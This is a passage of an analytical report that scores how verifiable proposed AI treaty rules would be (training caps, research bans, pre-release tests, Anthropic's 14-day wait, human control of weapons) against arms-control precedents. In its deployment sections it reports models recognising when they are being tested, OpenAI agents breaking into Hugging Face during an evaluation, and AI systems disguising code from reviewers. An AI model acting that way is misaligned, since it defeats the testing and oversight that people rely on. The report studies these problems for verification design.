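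The later score also assumes that the cap stays at 10²⁴. If states lowered it threefold a year for five years, it would be about 4 × 10²¹, and 16 chips could exceed it in a week. Timing and undeclared activity would then each score 0 again, for a total of 4. A cap of 10²⁷ could score 7 today: 2 for trace, 2 for timing, and 1 for each of the others. Hidden sites would still keep it out of the high class, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed facility of up to 100,000 chips.

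### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified the treaty at the time, but both said in 1976 that they would respect the limit.

Everyone could detect a large test, but they disagreed about its size. Seismologists estimated yields from the magnitude of the shock, and the conversion depended on the rock. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. An error of 0.3 in magnitude then changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of nearly 380. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakened seismic waves more than the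 rock at the main Soviet site did, so analysts who applied the Nevada conversion to Soviet tests overestimated the yields.

From 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. That year, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. A new protocol then gave both countries the right to take such measurements, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

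The ten-year record depends on the start date a forecaster chooses. From 1976 to 1986, the parties probably kept the limit, although one accused the other of breaking it. From 1990 to 2000, they certainly kept it, but this is weak evidence for a base rate because the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

Estimates of training computation could cause the same kind of dispute. Suppose verifiers learn that 1,000 H100s trained a model for 25 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the cap. If each chip used half of its 16-bit capacity, the total is 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above it. Two governments could therefore agree on the number of chips and the training time but disagree about whether there was a breach. Negotiators could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing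 in advance on how to convert chip time into FLOP. They could also treat small excesses as matters for consultation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

### Adequate verification as a political judgement

Better measurement does not settle how much doubt a government should accept. Daley draws this lesson from the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, though he notes that other disagreements, including over how inspections would work, were also obstacles to a complete test ban.

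He takes another example from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. How much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other evidence a violator would leave. Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and what would happen to a state that got caught.

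Daley expects the same contest over computing thresholds. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run verifiers must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. They would also have to decide how to count a run spread over several companies, and when better algorithms have made the threshold obsolete. Some objections would expose real defects, but opponents trying to block the agreement would also present their objections as engineering requirements.

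Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use that confirm compliance may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A government that fears such leaks will share less, which leaves other governments with more doubt and gives treaty opponents in those countries a reason to demand more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what information leaves its sites, and having both sides test the methods together before they take up negotiating positions. He accepts that nobody has shown that this is possible against a hostile state.

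His main example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which is easier to accept than a cap because both sides could keep developing AI. The argument is stronger for a cap, since a state that kept it while its rival cheated would fall behind. Disputes about adequacy do not change the cap's verifiability score, but they affect whether states adopt the cap and whether one later cites unresolved doubts as grounds for leaving.

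### The enrichment limits in the Iran nuclear deal

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had stronger verification than the test ban did in its early years, but its limits lasted a shorter time. Iran agreed to a 15-year limit on enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Iran also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas it enriched. The limits took effect in January 2016. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the declared plants, took samples and used instruments that measured enrichment continuously.

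The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the enrichment limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in May 2018. In July 2019, Iran announced that it was exceeding both limits, and inspectors soon confirmed it. By April 2021, it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The limits therefore failed within the first ten years through open abandonment, with no known hidden breach of either one. (The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, which may have made it easier to leave.)

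On the five-item sheet, the enrichment limits might score 8, losing one point each for distinguishability and undeclared activity. The test limit might have scored 7 in 1976, when neither side had access to the other's test site, and 9 under the later protocol. With today's tools, the training cap falls in the low class and none of these scores does, so neither case provides a base rate for it, even if the provisions look similar. If the technical work succeeds, the 1976 test limit is a reasonable match for the cap in December 2031.

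Iran would also have given more warning by openly abandoning its nuclear deal than a state would by openly abandoning a training cap. When the deal took effect, American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. A state that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

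## Bans on algorithmic research

Better algorithms can make a training cap obsolete without anyone breaking it, so the 2025 draft also restricts the research that produces them. Scher and colleagues list four kinds of work:

- methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the caps
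- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort algorithmic research into controlled research, which states would monitor, and banned research, which they would have to prevent. States also could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would remain unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities.

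Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary here because developers can improve AI with more computation or with better algorithms, and a treaty that limits only computation would leave them free to improve the algorithms. They worry about gains in efficiency, and also that a different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly matter.

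### How much computing power research needs

Limits on computing power alone would slow some research, but probably not enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose developers published detailed accounts of their training, and estimates from the original papers how much computing power each took. A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

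About half the innovations took no more than roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which 8 H100s can perform in under four days. A researcher could therefore break the 2025 draft's research ban without exceeding its limits on unmonitored chips and training runs.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method holds up in larger models, and the secret methods of closed companies, so they probably understate the hardware researchers used. However, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The hardware capacity used to develop innovations has roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s.

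Some ideas also need a large test before anyone can rely on them. Engineers report that many methods work in small experiments and fail in big ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available computing power. If that were generally true, limits on computing power would have much of the effect of a research ban. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have favoured methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a treaty, they would have reason to look for methods that work at a small scale.

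In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used small language models to test innovations that help at any scale. Together, these innovations gave the same benefit as up to 3.5 times more computation. That is a little more than a year of progress at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use.

The effect of scale also makes a research ban harder to define. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the measured size of an improvement depends on the older algorithm chosen for comparison, and that progress can look unlimited against one algorithm and non-existent against another. If a treaty banned methods that "dramatically" reduce computation, two governments could test the same method and disagree about whether the ban covered it. To prevent this, negotiators would have to specify the baseline algorithm and the size of run for the test.

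### Scher's 28 mechanisms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the most detailed study of how to check a research ban. Scher, who co-wrote the 2025 draft, leaves open which research states should prohibit and asks how they could tell whether others were complying. His main reason for optimism is that few people can do such research. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable.

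Verifiers could keep in touch with 30,000 people by interviewing each of them once a year. That would take about 120 interviews each working day, which two large governments could easily manage. Finding someone who was never put on the list would be much harder.

Scher describes 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants |
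| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do |
| Preventing the spread of knowledge and tools | 3 | Security for algorithms, limits on AI that can do AI research |

Many of these measures have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A less encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state but have never done so. Under the 2025 draft AI treaty, such an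 inspection would need consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own territory.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects, and automated checks to work best at declared organisations. He also sees value in reviewing training runs for new methods. A secret group could make discoveries on a few hidden chips but would want large clusters to exploit them, most of which would be monitored. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, because the group could use its discoveries there without anyone reviewing the code.

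He is uncertain how easy verification would be, and sees grounds for both optimism and pessimism. Five of the 28 mechanisms discourage or prevent research instead of detecting it, so they are not verification in the usual sense. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Because that guess concerns how many people would try, a forecaster should use it to estimate the chance of a hidden breach and leave it out of the verifiability score. The guess fits companies and academics better than a secret state programme, whose staff would be following orders.

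### Research done by AI

Automating research could leave verifiers with few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers. Scher points out that a covert project now needs both experts and computing power, but would need only computing power once AI could do the research. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at leading companies, though people still directed it. In August, Anthropic's Claude models led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude models did the grading, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. In September, OpenAI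 announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave leading models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains. This result is the most relevant to a research ban, which is meant to stop new methods, but it comes from a comparison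 with only one human innovation.

AI agents can do useful work on small budgets. Clark (2026) describes a benchmark in *Import AI 481* in which agents received $10, $50 or $200 to build the best model they could for each of 21 tasks. Stronger agents reliably did better with more money, and in 28 per cent of attempts the agents trained a new model from scratch or new parts for an existing one. These tasks are not frontier research, but verifiers would find it very hard to notice budgets of this size.

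Automation could make research inside declared organisations easier to check because AI agents leave written records, but the volume of records is a problem. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. That system looks for dangerous actions rather than banned research, but treaty inspectors would face a similar volume and would have to trust automated screening for nearly all of it.

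Inspectors would also have to interpret what they found. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people with unusual access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes going further by embedding outside evaluators who would see about as much as the company's own risk teams. A company may grant that access to evaluators it has chosen but refuse it to inspectors from a rival state.

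### Scores for three wordings

How verifiable a research ban is depends heavily on its wording. Three versions, simplified from the ideas above, might read as follows:

- **All research:** nobody may do research to make general-purpose AI more capable.
- **Large experiments:** nobody may carry out an experiment for that purpose on more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.
- **New methods:** nobody may use a method that is not on an approved list in a monitored training run, which under the draft means a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

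With today's tools, they might score as follows:

| Item | All research | Large experiments | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0: ideas and small tests leave little evidence | 1: power use and records | 2: developers submit code, and records last |
| Distinguishability | 0: much of it looks like permitted research | 1: inspectors must examine the work | 1: reviewers must compare code with the list |
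| Access | 1: interviews and audits, but not of everyone | 1: inspections, but not of every site | 1: developers would resist showing some code |
| Timing | 0: a discovery can spread at once | 1: a research programme needs many experiments | 2: review comes before the run |
| Undeclared activity | 0: no good way to find small groups | 0: no good way to find sites of 1,000 chips | 2: the rule covers only monitored runs |
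| Total | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Class | Low | Middle | High |

A ban on algorithmic research scores higher for verifiability when it restricts what people do with large computers rather than what they think about, and higher still when it specifies what they must submit to a reviewer. MARPOL similarly became easier to verify when it added a rule on tanker equipment to its limits on discharges. A list of approved methods helps because a reviewer only has to check whether a method is on it, without predicting how dangerous the method might become. However, the list would also exclude many harmless improvements.

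The third version is easy to verify partly because it forbids little. A state could invent new methods lawfully and then use them in a hidden training run. The hidden run would break the rules on chips or training but not the ban on new methods, so a forecaster could record full compliance with the ban while the treaty failed. If the rule also covered hidden runs, its score for undeclared activity would fall to 0 and its total to 6, in the middle class. A scorer who thought a skilled programmer could disguise a new method from reviewers would take off another point.

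The score of 4 for large experiments is no more certain. It is one point above the score for the 10²⁴ FLOP training cap, entirely because of timing. A state that completes one prohibited training run has a finished model, whereas a single experiment usually settles only one question in a longer programme. Someone who expected a few experiments to be decisive would put both rules in the low class.

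If AI does most research by December 2031, the ban on all research will probably still score about 1. Declared organisations would have better records, but a hidden project would need fewer people who might report it. The ban on large experiments could reach 5 if states had tracked new chips in the meantime. There is little reason to change the score of 8 for the ban on new methods, because automated reviewers might get better at spotting unfamiliar code while other AI systems get better at disguising it.

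### The Biological Weapons Convention

A ban on all algorithmic research scores 1 for verifiability, the same as the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on production, so the two belong in the same group. The convention is less ambitious because it bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons but not research. It created no inspectorate to distinguish weapons work from permitted research.

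The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, which did weapons work under the cover of civilian drug and vaccine research and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980, the United States publicly said it suspected a breach, but it could not prove one. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

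Pasechnik was the kind of informant Scher relies on most, but he came forward more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Until then, outsiders had not been able to settle whether the Soviet Union was complying, despite the programme's size and a fatal accident. A covert AI project could be far smaller and might never have an accident that outsiders could observe.

South Africa, a member since 1975, began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme in 1981. Most other members probably complied, but many of them had no wish for such weapons, so a compliance rate that counted every member equally would look high. The Soviet Union's conduct is more relevant to an AI treaty led by the United States and China, because the Soviet Union was one of the two states that mattered most.

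### The line drawn in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty avoided trying to verify research. Article V banned the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty did not define "develop", but during ratification in 1972 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the ban applied once a prototype or early working model left the laboratory for field testing. He said an important reason was that laboratory work would be difficult to verify with national technical means. He also reported that the Soviet delegation understood the term the same way. That September, the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, told his country's legislature that the treaty placed no limits on research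 and experimental work on missile defence.

On the five-item sheet, the ban on field testing might have scored 8 in 1972, losing one point each for distinguishability and undeclared activity. A ban with the same purpose that also covered laboratories would have scored 0 for trace and fallen into the low class. The difference would have come from which activities the negotiators chose to ban.

Neither country established a breach of this ban between 1972 and 1982. In the mid-1980s, American officials called Soviet work on movable radars a potential violation, though they considered the evidence ambiguous. Observable tests can help, as they did with the treaty's related ban on testing air-defence equipment as if it were part of a missile defence. In 1973 and 1974, the United States observed an air-defence radar operating during Soviet missile tests. It raised its concern in 1975, and the activity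 soon stopped.

The later dispute was over what the treaty meant. In 1985, the Reagan administration argued that Article V did not prohibit developing and testing space-based defences that used new technologies, such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating and ratification records and rejected this reading in 1987, and the Clinton administration returned to the traditional one in 1993. A government that wanted to use a powerful new AI method could similarly claim that the method was only a variation on an approved one.

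The ban on field testing is closest in form to a ban on large AI experiments, because both allow early research and apply when someone tries an idea at scale. However, the ban on AI experiments gets the same score as the ban on new methods. Satellites and radars could observe a missile test from far away, but an AI experiment on 1,000 chips looks like any other data centre work from outside. A missile defence also needed years of construction after its tests, whereas a developer can use a successful training method the same day. A forecaster who matched the two rules by form alone would expect too much compliance with the AI rule.

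### Why a small class gives a wide range

Very few treaties have tried to restrict research or early development, so the low-verifiability class has few members that resemble a research ban. Besides the Biological Weapons Convention, one candidate is Iran's promise in the 2015 nuclear deal not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. In 2017, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that its tools for checking this part of the deal were limited, while Russia denied that the agency had any authority to check it. The public record does not settle whether Iran kept the promise.

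One failure supports only a weak conclusion. If the true compliance rate in a class is *p*, the chance that all *n* of its recorded cases end in failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a forecaster treats a rate as plausible as long as this chance is at least 5 per cent. The highest plausible rate is then:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases, all of them failures | Highest plausible compliance rate |
|---|---|
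| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |

The Biological Weapons Convention alone is therefore compatible with almost any compliance rate. So is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because one success would not be very surprising even if states complied with only one such provision in ten.

The Iranian promise adds little evidence because its outcome is unknown. If Iran broke it, the class has two failures and the highest plausible compliance rate is 78 per cent. If Iran kept it, the observed rate is 50 per cent and, by the same test, any true rate between about 3 and 97 per cent is plausible.

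## Rules on how AI systems are deployed

Limits on chips, training runs and research all govern how people build AI systems. A treaty could also govern deployment, meaning the use of a finished system. Harack and colleagues think this is generally harder to regulate than development, for four reasons:

- People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for purposes that the request may not reveal. A security specialist and a criminal may ask a model to find the same flaw in a program.
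- Checking how people use a model exposes more private and secret information than checking how a company trained it.
- A small amount of use may be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so verifiers would have to examine a large share of all use.
- Most methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer.

How much these difficulties matter depends on the rule. A company can't release a model to the public in secret, so others can easily see when a rule on public release applies. It is harder to observe what staff do with a model inside the company before its release, or whether an army at war has a person approve each strike by an armed drone. A single score for "deployment rules" would average these very different cases, so a forecaster should score public release, internal use and military use separately.

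### Tests before public release

Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule on public release that would require developers to test each frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and confirm the reduction with more tests, before deploying the model on a large scale.

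Verifiers could repeat the tests themselves, but they would also need to know that customers were using the model that had passed. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of LMArena, a leaderboard where the public votes for the better of two models' answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. LMArena doesn't test safety, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test.

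If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and compare them with the tested model's. If customers use the model over the internet, they see only its answers. A verifier with a copy of the tested model could send the same questions to both and compare the replies, but the company might recognise the verifier's account and treat it differently. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Verifiers of AI models could likewise pose as ordinary customers.

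A model may also behave differently in a test even if the company deceives no one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons tests shortly before release are insufficient. Verifiers could therefore correctly confirm that the right model had passed its tests and still be wrong about how it behaves.

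Harack and colleagues propose using fingerprints to solve the substitution problem. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's contents, and in practice any change to the model changes the code. Hardware in a data centre would report the fingerprint of the model in use, and verifiers would compare it with that of the tested model. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. The scheme would not check models run on computers outside it.

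Verifiers could also check a random sample of answers. The company would first give them a fingerprint of its complete records, so that it could not alter them later, and the verifiers would then choose which answers to examine. If the company used an untested model for 5 per cent of its answers, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. But if 10 dangerous answers were hidden among a million, even a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking which model a company is running than to enforcing a ban on rare, dangerous uses, which it would usually miss.

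### Anthropic's 14-day promise

Tests before an AI model's release come too late for risks that arise inside the company developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

Companies also use new models internally to help build the next ones. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a limit on how soon they can do this. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would voluntarily adopt a shorter wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic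 is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

Suppose Anthropic finishes training such a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 April. On 5 March, one engineer asks the model to make the company's training code more efficient, which breaks the promise, and another asks it to look for weaknesses in its own safety training, which does not break it. Both requests run on the same computers and may involve some of the same code. The public sees only the release, more than two weeks after the waiting period has ended.

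To judge compliance, an outsider would need answers to four questions:

| Question | What the public could learn | What an evaluator inside the company could learn |
|---|---|---|
| When did training end? | Only what Anthropic announces | The date in the training records |
| Did the model advance the frontier? | Test results after release | Internal test results before release |
| Who used it during the 14 days? | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | The accounts and sessions in the access logs |
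| Was the work capabilities research? | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | The content of sessions and the explanations of staff |

Even people inside the company could answer some of these questions differently. Developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so they could disagree about when the 14 days begin. Research that makes a model more reliable may improve both its safety and its capabilities.

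Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access that might help them verify compliance with deployment rules. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says one purpose of such access is to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

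Six people could not read every session. If one in 1,000 sessions with the new model broke the promise, a random sample of 500 would have a 39 per cent chance of including a breach, and the evaluators would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. They would also have to recognise the breach when they read it. Their task would be much easier if Anthropic gave access during the 14 days only to the staff who test the model, because they would then only have to check a list of accounts, but this restriction would also prevent some harmless work.

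A treaty that required a similar wait would be harder to verify than Anthropic's promise, because inspectors might come from a rival country and a company or government might train a model in secret. But a violator would gain little from any one breach. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Cheating on one 14-day wait brings at most two weeks' use of a somewhat better model, far less than a violator could gain by breaking a training cap.

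The same fact limits what the promise can achieve. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's own estimates for earlier milestones: the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both estimates assume that developers observe the wait for every new model. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, calculates a delay of 84 days by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. A forecaster could reasonably expect developers to keep such a rule but the rule to change little.

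### Human control of weapons

Military rules are the least verifiable of the three. Consider a rule that a person must approve each attack by an AI-enabled weapon. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be identical except for their software. Harack and colleagues examine four ways in which a state could try to prove that its weapons comply with rules of this kind, and all of them have serious problems:

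1. **Show that the AI can't fire the weapon.** Inspectors would have to study the weapon's design, and almost any detail could help an enemy defeat it. The owner could also evade the restriction by having an automated system elsewhere send the command to fire.
2. **Show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy.** This also requires inspectors to see details of the design.
3. **Show that the weapon contains an approved model.** The owner could install different software after the inspection. A permanent lock would prevent this, but armed forces update their software often. The hardware needed to prove which model a weapon contains does not appear to exist yet, and an enemy might steal the model from a captured weapon.
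4. **Show records of how the weapon was used.** The state could send others a fingerprint of its records during a conflict and let neutral analysts examine the records themselves years later. This needs no speculative technology, but the analysts would learn about the state's operations, staff and equipment, and other states might not trust evidence that arrives so late.

Five years of engineering could help with the third and fourth methods, but it would do less to make armed forces willing to let foreigners examine their weapons or combat records. Harack and colleagues' rating for weapons therefore barely improves over five years, unlike their rating for data centres, where the obstacles are mainly technical.

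Complete records might not settle what counts as human control. If five officers approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, each has an average of five minutes per target. A log would show that they approved the attacks, but not whether they assessed the targets or merely accepted the machine's suggestions. Harack and colleagues note that international discussions have moved from technical definitions of autonomy towards whether a responsible chain of human command remains in place. States apply their own interpretations of such rules, and others can see very little of how they do it.

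Rules on nuclear launch involve fewer people and systems, but these are even more secret. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders might know little about whether a country complies with such a rule. In the mid-1980s, for example, the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter so that its forces could still retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Western public learned of it only in the 1990s, and accounts differed on how much of it was automatic. A government that let a rival inspect such a system would risk showing the rival how to disable it.

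### Scores for the three rules

With today's tools, treaty versions of the three rules might score as follows:

| Item | Tests before public release | 14-day wait before internal research use | Human approval of each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 2: the release is public | 1: logs, which the company controls | 1: wreckage and logs, which may not show who decided |
| Distinguishability | 1: testers must compare the tested model with the one in use | 0: much forbidden work looks like permitted work | 0: the same weapon can operate with or without approval |
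| Access | 1: companies admit some testers, but states may resist foreign ones | 1: some audits, but not of all internal work | 0: inspections reveal military secrets |
| Timing | 1: a company can withdraw a model it hosts | 1: each breach gains only a few days | 0: the attack is already over |
| Undeclared activity | 2: nobody can release a model to the public in secret | 0: no good way to find unannounced models | 0: owners can change software after an inspection |
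| Total | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Class | Middle | Low | Low |

The score for public release is one point below the high class, and reliable fingerprints could raise it to 8 by December 2031. A model with published parameters would already score 7. Its distinguishability score would rise to 2, because anyone can compare the files, but its timing score would fall to 0, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

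The score for the 14-day wait depends heavily on who is checking. If METR's staff can read the relevant logs and question employees, Anthropic's own promise could gain a point each for distinguishability and undeclared activity. That would bring its score to 5 and put it in the middle class. Whoever checks the treaty version could not count on such access.

A rule requiring human approval of attacks might score 3 by December 2031, still in the low class, if states agreed to keep tamper-resistant records and let neutral analysts see some of them. A ban on automated nuclear launch would probably score 0 today, because a breach might leave no evidence outside the launch system until someone used that system.

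### Compliance with the laws of war

Treaties on how armies may fight are the closest historical match for rules on military AI. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) presents a dataset on how well states complied with these treaties in twentieth-century interstate wars. The dataset covers nine issues, including chemical and biological weapons, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians.

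Each entry describes how one state behaved towards one enemy on one issue, so Britain's treatment of German prisoners and Germany's treatment of British prisoners in the same war are separate entries. Morrow and Jo recorded five dimensions of compliance, including data quality, and then constructed a single measure. Recording data quality lets a forecaster check whether the apparent rate of compliance changes when poorly documented cases are left out.

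This counting method gives large wars a lot of weight. A war between two states produces 2 × 9 = 18 possible entries. If five states fight three others, and each fights every state on the other side, there are 5 × 3 × 2 × 9 = 270. The entries within one war are also related, because allies often follow the same policy and enemies respond to each other. A forecaster who wants a base rate should calculate compliance within each war and then average across wars.

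Morrow and Jo found that compliance varied across issues in line with how much scope individuals had to commit violations. According to Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, limits on targeting civilians generally failed, and the rules on prisoners of war worked in some cases but not in others. Using poison gas normally requires a decision by senior commanders, special supplies and trained troops, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. MARPOL's equipment rule and discharge limits differed in a similar way.

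Reciprocity also helps explain compliance. States tended to respond in kind to what their enemies did, and treaties strengthened this tendency by making clear which acts were violations. However, states were more likely to respond in kind to violations by individuals than to violations that were state policy. The threat of retaliation may therefore be a weaker safeguard against a government that deliberately adopts a forbidden weapon.

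A rule requiring human approval of each attack would depend on many operators, often under pressure, so it resembles the rules on prisoners and civilians more than the ban on poison gas. Human control of nuclear launch depends on a few senior officials, as a decision to use gas does. But a gas attack has victims and witnesses, and the other side can threaten to reply with gas, whereas a state can't respond in kind to an automated launch system it doesn't know about. States would therefore probably comply less with a ban on such systems than they have with the ban on chemical weapons.

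The rules on civilians are a problem for the whole method. Attacks on civilians leave bodies, ruins and witnesses, so a ban on them would score well for trace, even if outsiders could not always tell a deliberate attack from a mistake. The ban could easily reach the middle class for verifiability, yet its compliance record is poor. Governments that fear defeat may accept the consequences of being discovered. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article on the targeting of civilians in interstate wars, argues that warring states can be induced to comply when they expect other states to coerce them, but few states could coerce the United States or China. Forecasters should therefore keep wartime rules separate from peacetime ones, even when their verifiability scores are similar.

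The ten-year test needs an adjustment as well, because a state that fights no war can't break a rule that applies only in war. If *w* is the probability of a relevant war within ten years, and *b* the probability of a breach in such a war, then:

P(kept) = 1 − (*w* × *b*)

With invented values of 0.2 for *w* and 0.6 for *b*, the probability is 0.88. It is this high mostly because war is unlikely, and the rule would probably fail in a war, when it was needed. A ban on possessing certain autonomous weapons would be different, since a state could break it in peacetime.

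### How well AI companies have kept their pledges

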